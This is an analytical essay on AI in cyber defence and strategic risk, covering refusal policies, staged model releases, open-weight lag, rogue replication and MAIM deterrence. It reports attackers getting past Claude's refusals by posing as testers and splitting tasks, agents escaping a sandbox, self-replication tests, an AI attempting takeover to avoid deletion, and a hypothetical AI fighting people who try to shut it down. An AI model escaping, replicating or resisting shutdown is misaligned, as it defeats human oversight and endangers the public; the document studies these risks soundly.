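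Because proportionality requires a comparison, an attack on a shielded target may still be lawful if the target is important enough, so a group that uses shields can't be certain they will work. Some states call off these attacks and others go ahead, and occasional success may be enough to keep the tactic attractive. *Addressing the Use of Human Shields* (Vestner, 2019) proposes stronger enforcement, public communication that discredits the practice, and engagement to prevent it.

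Accusing an enemy of using human shields can also become an excuse for harming civilians. *Human Shields* (2017) discusses the end of Sri Lanka's civil war, when the Tamil Tigers' abuse of civilians served as a defence for the government's own deliberate and indiscriminate attacks on civilians. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Human Shields* challenges the legal debate itself, because the accusation can make harm to civilians seem lawful.

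A defensive AI could follow a rule like proportionality, which would let it disconnect a hospital server when leaving the server online would clearly do more harm. An intruder could then no longer count on being safe there. But the AI would have to estimate both harms during an attack, and the intruder may be able to mislead it. The Sri Lankan case also illustrates a further risk, since operators might cite an attacker's tricks as a reason to drop every limit.

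The parallel with human shields is weaker for refusals. Calling off an attack spares the people being used as shields, but refusing to explain malware to the company it has infected may protect nobody. So correcting a mistaken refusal does much less harm than ignoring human shields, as long as the provider can tell who is asking.

### Identity, secrecy and a second system

Campbell recommends treating authorisation as a signal from the surrounding system, not as text in the request. A provider could check an organisation's identity once and attach the result to its account, as vetted access schemes do. This would stop strangers from gaining access just by claiming to be defenders. But it would make approved accounts worth stealing, so the provider would still need to watch for unusual use.

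Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose. They would consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests. A request to check private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack, while a request to find the flaws, exploit them and locate targets contributes almost everything. Honest defenders wouldn't need to guess which explanation of their purpose would get an answer. But an attacker can divide a large task into small requests that each look harmless, and Linder and colleagues accept that providers also need to look for patterns across requests.

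Another remedy is to hide the limits. In the example with ten kinds of attack, suppose the defender has a 20% chance of catching and expelling the attacker at each attempt. An attacker who knows which kind will work succeeds 80% of the time, but one who has to try the kinds in random order succeeds only about 36% of the time. If the forbidden response changed at random after every attempt, that success rate would fall to about 29%.

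A public model's refusals are hard to keep secret, because anyone with an account can see what it refuses. Anthropic tests Opus 5's filters with an automated attacker that gets 400 calls, is told when a filter blocks it, and can go back and try another approach. That attacker rarely obtains harmful help, but real attackers could use the same trial and error to map the refusals. An organisation can more easily hide its own settings, such as how many machines its AI may disconnect at once. It can also vary some of them randomly, but not a rule that protects patients.

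A fallback system helps most if its limits differ from those of the main model. Suppose a defender's main model refuses 10% of its requests and a second model also refuses 10%. If the refusals are unrelated, both models refuse only 1% of the requests. If the second model refuses half of what the first does, both refuse 5%, and if they refuse exactly the same requests, the second adds nothing. Models trained to avoid the same area of meaning may well refuse similar requests, so an organisation should test a fallback on the requests that its main model refuses.

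A restricted model may also hand flagged requests to a weaker one. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes them to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says this makes Fable 5.1's performance on security tasks nearly identical to the older model's. This is better than no answer, but an attacker who can set off the filter can make the defender rely on the weaker model.

### Why defenders might still publish their limits

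Predictable limits also have advantages. A hospital needs to know what a defensive AI will refuse to do before it can decide whether to rely on it and prepare fallbacks for those refusals. Neighbouring organisations and foreign governments have less reason to fear a system they know will stay inside its owner's network. If its limits were secret, they might assume it could attack them, and they might prepare to strike first.

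An organisation can provide much of this reassurance and still keep some details secret. It could announce that its AI never enters other people's computers, and let outsiders verify this, while hiding how many machines the AI may disconnect and how long it waits for approval. But attackers would learn from the announcement that their own servers are safe from the defensive AI, though not from the police or the company that hosts them.

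## Giving defenders stronger models first

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders models that the public could not use at all, or could use only with more refusals.

These staged releases combine denial, which means keeping attackers from obtaining capable unrestricted AI, with outmatching, which means being able to beat attackers who already have it. Even a few months of denial can help with outmatching, because flaws that defenders fix in that time stay fixed after attackers catch up.

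### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept it from the public and offered it to the members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes as a "head start" for defenders. The 12 launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access, and about 150 more joined in June, according to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

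A May progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's reason is that details of an unpatched flaw help attackers, so the industry usually waits 90 days before publishing them. But withholding the details also makes the company's claims hard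 to check.

By September the backlog was larger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, still only 1.6% of the findings. The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks, because among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

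Large companies coped better. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. After the launch, the Glasswing firms' monthly disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra per firm. The Glasswing firms still fixed flaws as quickly as before when outsiders reported them. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, their disclosures rose by only about 40%, though that comparison ends in May.

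These results don't rule out a backlog at the large companies, because Mosk could count only the flaws they had disclosed. The increase is about 470 disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because the 10,000 flaws came from about 50 organisations and some may never need a public notice.

### What OpenAI unlocks, and for whom

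OpenAI sells its strongest models publicly and vets people who want fewer refusals. It expanded this scheme, Daybreak, in August 2026, when many defenders were facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders need advanced AI before attackers use it at scale.

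Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table gives the rules OpenAI had published by the end of November for its two Astra models and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model.

| Access | Who qualifies | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Standard safeguards, unless their organisation also has Red | Standard safeguards | No access |
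| Red | Approved businesses, but not individuals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Separate approval needed |

The standard service is meant for work such as reviewing code and writing patches. Blue reduces refusals for malware analysis, incident response and similar tasks, but Blue alone does this only for less capable models such as GPT-6 Sol. Red covers advanced security tests and research into new flaws. Every Red organisation can use the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find unknown flaws and chain several exploits together, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Public users who ask Astra for help with such work should expect a refusal.

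Defenders using Red still face restrictions. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, some refusals remain, and an administrator has to switch on the extra access. Vetting therefore reduces the handicap from refusals but leaves the legal limits on where a defender may act.

OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about the results. In November it named Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the first users of GPT-6 Cyber and said it had used the model in its research on Linux, the open-source operating system. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces the announcement, which doesn't include a count of repaired flaws.

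### A race between two intervals

A head start is useful only if defenders finish their work before it ends. Let L be the time until attackers have an equally capable model. Let F be the time a defender needs to find a flaw, P the time to patch it and D the time until a particular system has the patch. That system is protected against that flaw when attackers catch up if

F + P + D < L.

The best public estimate of L comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short security tasks and almost 7 months behind on attacks against whole simulated networks, although AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence.

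Suppose that 1,000 systems contain the same flaw. A defender with early access finds it and takes until the end of the second month to check and patch it. Each month after that, the patch reaches 37% of the systems that still lack it. If attackers catch up after 4 months, 60% of the systems have the patch and 400 remain exposed. If they catch up after 7 months, 90% have it and 100 remain exposed.

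In this example, the average system waits about 66 days for an available patch, which is within the 60 to 90 days the ARPA-H official gave for industries outside healthcare. The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Systems patched after 4 months | Systems patched after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Patch ready after 2 months, average wait of 66 days | 60% | 90% |
| Patch ready after 1 month, same wait | 75% | 94% |
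| Patch ready after 2 months, half the wait | 84% | 99% |
| Patch ready after 2 months, average wait of 491 days, as in healthcare | 12% | 27% |

Human review is part of the two months before the patch is ready. An AI that could change other people's software without asking might save some of that time, but it would also install bad patches, which some systems in DARPA's contest often produced. Halving the time users take to install patches protects more systems than halving the preparation time, and it doesn't require a less restricted AI. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced a shift from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

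The example is too optimistic in two ways. First, defenders won't find every flaw that attackers later find with the same model. If they find 80% of those flaws, patching 90% of systems removes only 72% of the openings, and patching 60% removes 48%.

Second, attackers don't have to wait until L has passed, because a weaker model may be able to exploit a flaw once the patch has revealed it. Mosk found that public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' products increased roughly in line with their disclosures, while the number of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited stayed at about 6.5 a month. This is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise and rules out a doubling of attacks but not a smaller increase.

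### Open weights, stolen weights and false identities

Open-weight releases limit how long developers can keep strong models from attackers. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, monitor their use or ban a user, and anyone who has them can train the model not to refuse. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals without any training, by asking a few more times. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, helped with offensive work without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

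Newer tests differ on the size of the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had found for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

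In other tests the gap almost disappeared. Mediafax describes two simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals, in which a DeepSeek model reached 73% of the goals and a restricted-access version of GPT-6 Sol reached 81%. Most of the difference came from the harder scenario, where GPT-6 Sol reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek reached 21. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that another DeepSeek model beat every closed model tested in November at finding flaws planted in web applications. The test included models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic.

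These results are consistent if the lag depends on how difficult the attack is. Attackers may already be capable enough to attack a poorly protected website successfully, so denying them a better model does little to protect it. It does more to protect well-defended networks, which cheaper models can't yet break into.

Low prices shorten the lag in practice. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in the Vals test, compared with $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so $45 buys at least 15 attempts with the cheaper model. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 15 attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success. However, repeated attempts also give a defender more chances to notice, and they may keep failing for the same reason.

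Theft could end denial much sooner. An attacker who copied a model's weights would have the same model as the vetted defenders, and L would shrink to the time the theft took. Unauthorised access to a hosted model is less serious because the provider can cut it off. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* lists a news report that unauthorised users had reached Claude Mythos, which would be the less serious kind of breach.

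Attackers can also misuse the models that companies sell to the public. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the technical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as security testers and dividing the attack into small requests that looked harmless. A few of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts.

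GTG-1002 shows that refusals alone don't stop a determined attacker from using a model. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing and stop it, which it couldn't have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. The case also suggests that an attack can be effective with a human approving its main steps. The account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check most of it.

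### Who gets left out

One objection to vetting is that it gives the best protection to organisations that need it least. The launch partners of Project Glasswing were all based in the United States, and most were very large companies. Independent security researchers and Chinese and Russian firms didn't get Mythos Preview. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. A consultant with Red access can't use it to serve small clients under the ordinary terms, although OpenAI has a separate programme for partners.

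Supporters of staged release reply that large firms make the software everyone else uses. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small clinic gets the patch without needing access to an advanced model. OpenAI also widened its programme earlier in 2026 to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. But under the November rules, those individuals can get reduced refusals only from models weaker than Astra.

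Mosk found signs of an unexpected benefit for firms left out of Glasswing. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in code from other firms outside China. They seem to have moved to code where they didn't have to compete with Mythos, though part of the 57% fall may have continued an earlier decline.

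Neither reply helps an organisation with old equipment or software written only for its own use, because no large supplier will look for flaws in them. Excluding foreign firms can also harm the countries that exclude them. Attackers exploit flaws in Chinese-made routers and cameras to build networks of hijacked devices, which they can direct at targets anywhere.

### Whether to restrict open-weight models

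If open-weight models end defenders' head start, governments could try to ban them or limit their capabilities. Opponents argue that this would also take the models away from defenders. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model when hosted ones refused to help it investigate the July intrusion. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' data to another company, and a small security team can afford to check its own systems with one, though the low price also helps attackers. Hugging Face's Delangue argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

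Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that argument overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he says developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly, and that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defences.

Papadatos's point about speed is a good argument for delaying the release of new models. It is a weaker argument for banning models that are already public, because criminals would keep their copies and law-abiding defenders would have to give theirs up. A ban in one country also wouldn't bind developers in another, so it would depend on rival states accepting limits too.

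Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, tried something in between. It gave the model to trusted partners first and offered a service that scans code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The model was openly available by late October, so the trusted partners had a head start of at most about two and a half months. In the example above, that would have been barely enough time to prepare a patch, and only about a fifth of systems would have installed it.

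### How long denial lasts

By AISI's estimate, open-weight models should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI warned in July that the estimate might not hold for a jump as large as the one Mythos Preview made. The evidence suggests that Mythos Preview kept its lead at least until August. GLM-5.3 came out that month, and if it was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models, it matched those of January or February.

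OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the same lag applies, attackers could have an equivalent open-weight model between January and April 2027. In a December test, Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The designers had not planted a way in. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

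The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected services more easily than intended. So the test doesn't show that Astra could beat an alert defender. But it does suggest that a delay of several months can be valuable, since models can go from always failing to always succeeding in that time.

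A new model can also arrive before defenders have finished installing the patches prompted by the last one. Five months passed between the launches of Mythos Preview and Astra. In the example, a quarter of the systems would still lack the first patch by then, and the second model would already be producing new reports for the same maintainers. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration in these capabilities will slow.

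During each head start, denial greatly reduces the need for an unrestricted defender. Finding and patching flaws can usually wait for human approval, and vetted access removes many refusals. A company that installs patches within weeks can finish most of this work in 4 to 7 months. A hospital that takes 16 months to install them can't, so its defender will have to detect and stop attacks on systems that are still vulnerable.

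Withholding stronger models from attackers also doesn't protect against an AI that escapes from the company that made it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or against attackers who use older models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK government advised organisations after its December test to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Few organisations could do that if a person had to approve each patch, but they could approve routine updates in advance and keep a tested way to reverse them.

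## Rival states and rogue groups as opponents

Withholding strong models only postpones the day when many governments, companies and criminals have them. Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that such wide access could be catastrophic even if developers have solved the technical problem of making each AI do what its owner wants.

### Herd's proliferation argument

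Herd expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can, to follow its owner's orders. Such an AI is probably easier to build than one that serves everyone's interests, and the people who run AI projects enjoy power.

Herd thinks these owners may not try to stop others from building AGI. If AI improves fairly slowly, an early AGI couldn't disable every rival project at once. It would have to sabotage them through software and then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to order it.

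AGI would then spread, and it would soon be able to design better versions of itself without human help (recursive self-improvement). Eventually someone would order their AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, and keep improving until it finds a weapon that nobody can stop. Herd suggests it could work underground, or far from Earth if necessary.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Everyone would do better if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins, so each owner has a reason to strike early. Decent people will hesitate to risk mass death, so he expects the worst owner to move first.

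The danger grows with the number of owners of self-improving AI. Herd notes that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but only nine countries have them. Suppose each AI owner has an independent 1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 9% with nine owners and 63% with 100.

### The pivotal act

AI safety researchers use the term "pivotal act" for one action that prevents others from building dangerous AI. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes the broader use of the term for steps that only delay AGI by a few years or decades.

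Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no weak, safe system can perform a pivotal act. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks a real pivotal act would need only slightly less power.

Yudkowsky reasons that if people could stop all other developers without AI, they could do it now. They can't, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. The AI must therefore think of something people could not, and an AI that capable could also do enormous harm. Its safety would have to come from careful design rather than from weakness. He remarks that a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later.

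In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from 2021, Yudkowsky expects other groups to build AGI between three months and two years after the first group does. He thinks the first group would need longer than that to align a system powerful enough to stop the others.

This is a good argument against relying on a defender that is safe only because it lacks ability. It is weaker against a capable defender that needs permission to act, though a human approver might not understand its plan well enough to judge it. The claim that people can't act without AI also applies better to a single company than to governments, which could agree to restrict the supply of chips. When a participant in the chat suggested that the real difficulty was coordination, Yudkowsky answered that no plausible amount of coordination would be enough.

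AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposes spreading the work over many institutions in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He thinks this would make relations between AI companies and armed forces safer than if one company planned to act alone. A company that planned to shut down its rivals by force would give them, and their governments, a reason to attack it first. Critch accepts that his alternative requires solving many coordination problems and doesn't claim that people will solve them.

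### Replies that changed Herd's conclusions

One commenter argued that Herd's post contradicts itself. If the first attacker wins, the commenter reasoned, the attack must also stop everyone else from building a rival AI, so a pivotal act can't be as difficult as Herd claims. Herd agreed that the attack and the pivotal act require the same abilities, but replied that a pivotal act might be so bloody that decent owners would put it off.

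Two days after posting, he revised his conclusion. He thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits of their AI. He also thinks a handful of AIs under different governments could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely.

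Another commenter pointed out that peaceful owners would also have AIs, along with most of the resources, and could expand just as quickly. Herd answered that these owners would start later because they would be reluctant to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, over to military production. But a majority with 99 times the attacker's resources could delay for a while and still be ahead. If the attacker doubles its resources every four months and the majority doesn't grow at all, the attacker needs about 26 months to catch up. This lead helps only if the majority notices in time and the attacker can't win earlier with a single strike.

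Hiding may also be harder than Herd first suggested. A commenter noted that an AI that improves by training new models needs either a large cluster of commercial chips or the ability to make its own. The commenter said that such a cluster seems hard to run in secret, and that making chips takes extremely precise manufacturing, which would be very difficult for an AI of human-level intelligence. Herd accepted that this delays the danger until robots can do the factory work, which he expected within ten years. Until then, a law-abiding defender can look for large purchases of chips and electricity.

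Another reply was that each additional owner who wants peace strengthens the coalition against an aggressor. Herd conceded that nuclear deterrence might work this way, and wrote that restoring mutually assured destruction could be a workable strategy he had not considered. But he still doubts that a coalition would deter the owner of an AI that needs no allies and expects to survive the war.

Herd also cites Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion by listing what would make a pivotal act necessary. War between AIs would have to be decided by a weapon that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone would have to be able to develop it cheaply or quietly. A rogue group could develop such a weapon only if it were cheap. A rival state could pay for an expensive one, but would find it difficult to hide a large project from foreign spies.

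### Rogue groups and escaped AI

A rogue group or an escaped AI has few resources, but it can hide and has little to lose. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had limited expertise, yet they killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. With AI to guide them, a similar group might make a far deadlier weapon.

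An escaped AI might attack even when it is likely to fail. otto.barten and Martin point out that an AI that expects its developers to delete it has nothing to lose by attempting a takeover, and that it may overestimate its chances. Such attempts could be useful warnings if the early ones do limited damage.

To survive for long, an escaped AI would have to copy itself to computers its developers don't control. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two open-weight models could start a working copy of themselves when told to, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. But the models already had access to their own files and a suitable computer, so the test left out the hardest parts, which are getting the files and finding a computer to run them on.

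*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, covers more of those parts. Its 86 tasks include obtaining money and computing power, stealing model weights, and staying active on a new machine. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat. AISI later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

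None of these results covers the stronger models of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July took some of the same steps when they escaped their sandbox. But they were still running in OpenAI's own test, so the company could stop them once it understood what was happening. A developer would have no such way to stop an AI running from stolen weights on rented machines.

### Finding every copy

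Defenders would have to find the copies, get the owners of the machines to shut them down, and do this faster than new copies appear. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independent of the others, they have a 90% chance of finding all ten copies if there are ten, but only a 37% chance of finding all 100 if there are 100.

Defenders don't have to find every copy of a rogue AI at once. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, defenders remove 90% of them each month, and the survivors then double in number. Only 200 remain after the first month, and probably none after five or six. But if defenders remove only 40% a month, the number of copies grows by 20% a month. A slow, lawful campaign can therefore succeed if it removes more than half the copies in each doubling period. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR are less hopeful, because they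 expect a large population of rogue AIs to spread across many hidden groups of computers that authorities would struggle to locate.

This campaign uses the advantages of being in the majority. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, banks can freeze stolen money, and the police can seize machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to license sales of advanced AI chips and inspect the sites where owners say they keep them. Updated chips could report which country they are in and shut themselves down if they have been smuggled. None of these measures requires a defensive AI that acts without human approval. They become less useful if capable models can run on ordinary computers, which are too numerous to track.

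### Attacks that bypass the majority

A pandemic could make most of these advantages irrelevant. The group needs to release a pathogen only once, because the pathogen then spreads on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage here because a new disease spreads faster than people can develop a cure. otto.barten and Martin also rate biology as strongly favouring attack, though they call their ratings speculative.

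An approval rule matters more the longer approval takes. If an outbreak doubles every four days, 100 cases become about 119 during a one-day wait, and about 18,000 during a month's wait for permission to use a new test or treatment. If the month's delay comes from clinical trials or factories, letting the defensive AI act without asking would do little to shorten it. Governments can shorten it by testing designs and building production lines in advance. They can also require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which might prevent the attack.

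Power grids are another weak point. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that switches large numbers of hacked thermostats on and off every few minutes. The resulting surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. Even a country with 99% of the world's computing power could make little use of it without electricity. Some defenses that don't involve AI would help, such as keeping spare transformers and using thermostats that block rapid switching.

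When one successful attack can do serious harm, even a very low success rate is dangerous if many groups try. The defender needs to make every attempt harder, because it can't count on deterring every group.

### Deterring a rival state by sabotage

A rival state is stronger than a rogue group but easier to threaten. It may have as many chips as the defender and an equally good AI, and its intelligence agencies and armed forces can protect both. But other countries can threaten its cities, its leaders' hold on power, and its data centres, which are visible from space.

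Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a deterrence scheme on these vulnerabilities. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI when they published the scheme.

They expect a state to feel threatened whether its rival keeps control of a vastly superior AI or loses it. The state will therefore sabotage a project that seems likely to produce one. Knowing this, no state should start such a project. The responses form a ladder:

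1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the first steps would usually be enough. Protecting a project against the fourth step is hard because building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They recommend putting large data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

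MAIM suits a defender with restricted AI, because officials can order sabotage using spies, hackers and weapons they already have. The danger is that they decide too slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case where AI does research without people and makes ten years of progress in one. At that speed, a government that debates for a month gives its rival ten months' worth of normal progress, so the government would need to agree beforehand on what justifies an attack.

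### Where deterrence could fail

Critics doubt that states could tell in time when a rival has gone too far. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can produce a sudden advance without new buildings. A state might then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that fully automated AI research is too vague a trigger and may come too late, so states should set their limits earlier.

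A simple calculation shows why this criticism matters. Let G be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, L what it loses if rivals sabotage the project, and s the chance that they do so in time. The bid is unattractive on average only if

s > G / (G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter the state. If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance has to be at least about 91%. Rivals can lower this threshold by threatening to do more than break the project, but that makes a wider war more likely. Only certain failure would deter a rogue group with nothing to lose. The formula leaves out the risk that a state loses control of its own AI, and that risk should make its leaders more cautious.

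Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the problem of detection. They think espionage is easy because a single unknown flaw in a company's messaging software could expose most of its plans. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, without revealing secrets. They call this idea speculative and say it could help in the far future if AI development needs fewer computers or becomes less concentrated.

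Mistakes are also more likely under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is usually unmistakable. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on intelligence about what a project might become. Secret sabotage also resembles ordinary failure, so a state whose training run goes wrong may blame a rival that did nothing.

If deterrence fails, the most damaging restriction is one that slows AI development. A state with 99 times its opponent's resources can spend longer on safety tests and still stay ahead, but a state facing an equal can't do so for long. If both start with the same capacity, and the rival doubles its capacity every four months while the defender doubles its own every five, the rival will have 1.5 times the defender's capacity after a year and 2.3 times after two. Agreed limits would remove this pressure if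 each side could check that the other was complying.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China took a small step towards such an understanding in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day. The next exchange was due by November.

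An incident channel could be useful even without limits on AI development. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation and help China remove the agents. But OpenAI took more than a week to recognise its own agents' part in the July intrusion, so a government might not know what to report until the damage was done. The announced arrangements also fall well short of the inspections that MAIM would need to be reliable.

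### Whether defenders can break the law

How much the law limits a defensive AI depends on who operates it. otto.barten and Martin describe five legal forms such an AI could take, each with different powers.

| Legal form | What it may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few powers on anyone else's machines |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers within the country | Must usually wait for a crime, and cannot act abroad |
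| Army | Act abroad under the laws of war | Its actions may start a war, and it usually can't act against citizens |
| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad | Discovery may cause a conflict |
| Sovereign, an AI that performs the functions of a state | Anything the constitution allows | May need its own democratic mandate |

Under these limits, a police AI would have no grounds to stop an AI that gained control without committing a crime, for example by persuading people to hand over power. That AI's owner might also want it to take over, and would then refuse permission to shut it down.

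States can close some of these gaps because they make the law. In December 2023 the FBI used a court order to delete malicious software from hundreds of privately owned routers that hackers linked to the Chinese state had hijacked. The FBI didn't have to ask each owner first. The order covered only routers in the United States, and a router could become infected again if its owner restarted it without further protection. A legislature could give a defensive AI similar powers in advance, with a judge reviewing its actions soon afterwards.

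A government can ask other countries for help, threaten sanctions or use force. If it does none of these, rogue groups benefit, because they can move their computers to a country that won't cooperate. Legal limits on searching and shutting down other people's machines therefore hamper defence against rogue groups more than any other restriction. Against a rival state, the risk of war is a bigger obstacle than the law, since governments already authorise espionage and military operations.

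otto.barten and Martin warn that broader powers could also threaten the citizens they are meant to protect, and that legislators may not pass permissive rules unless the public understands the danger. They expect that the more powerful an AI is, the stronger the backlash will be if it breaks the law. In the discussion of Herd's post, one commenter imagines an AI that rightly sabotages dangerous projects while most people see no danger. The public tries to shut it down, and it has to fight the people it was protecting. An AI that accepted shutdown would avoid that fight but would have to stop defending them.

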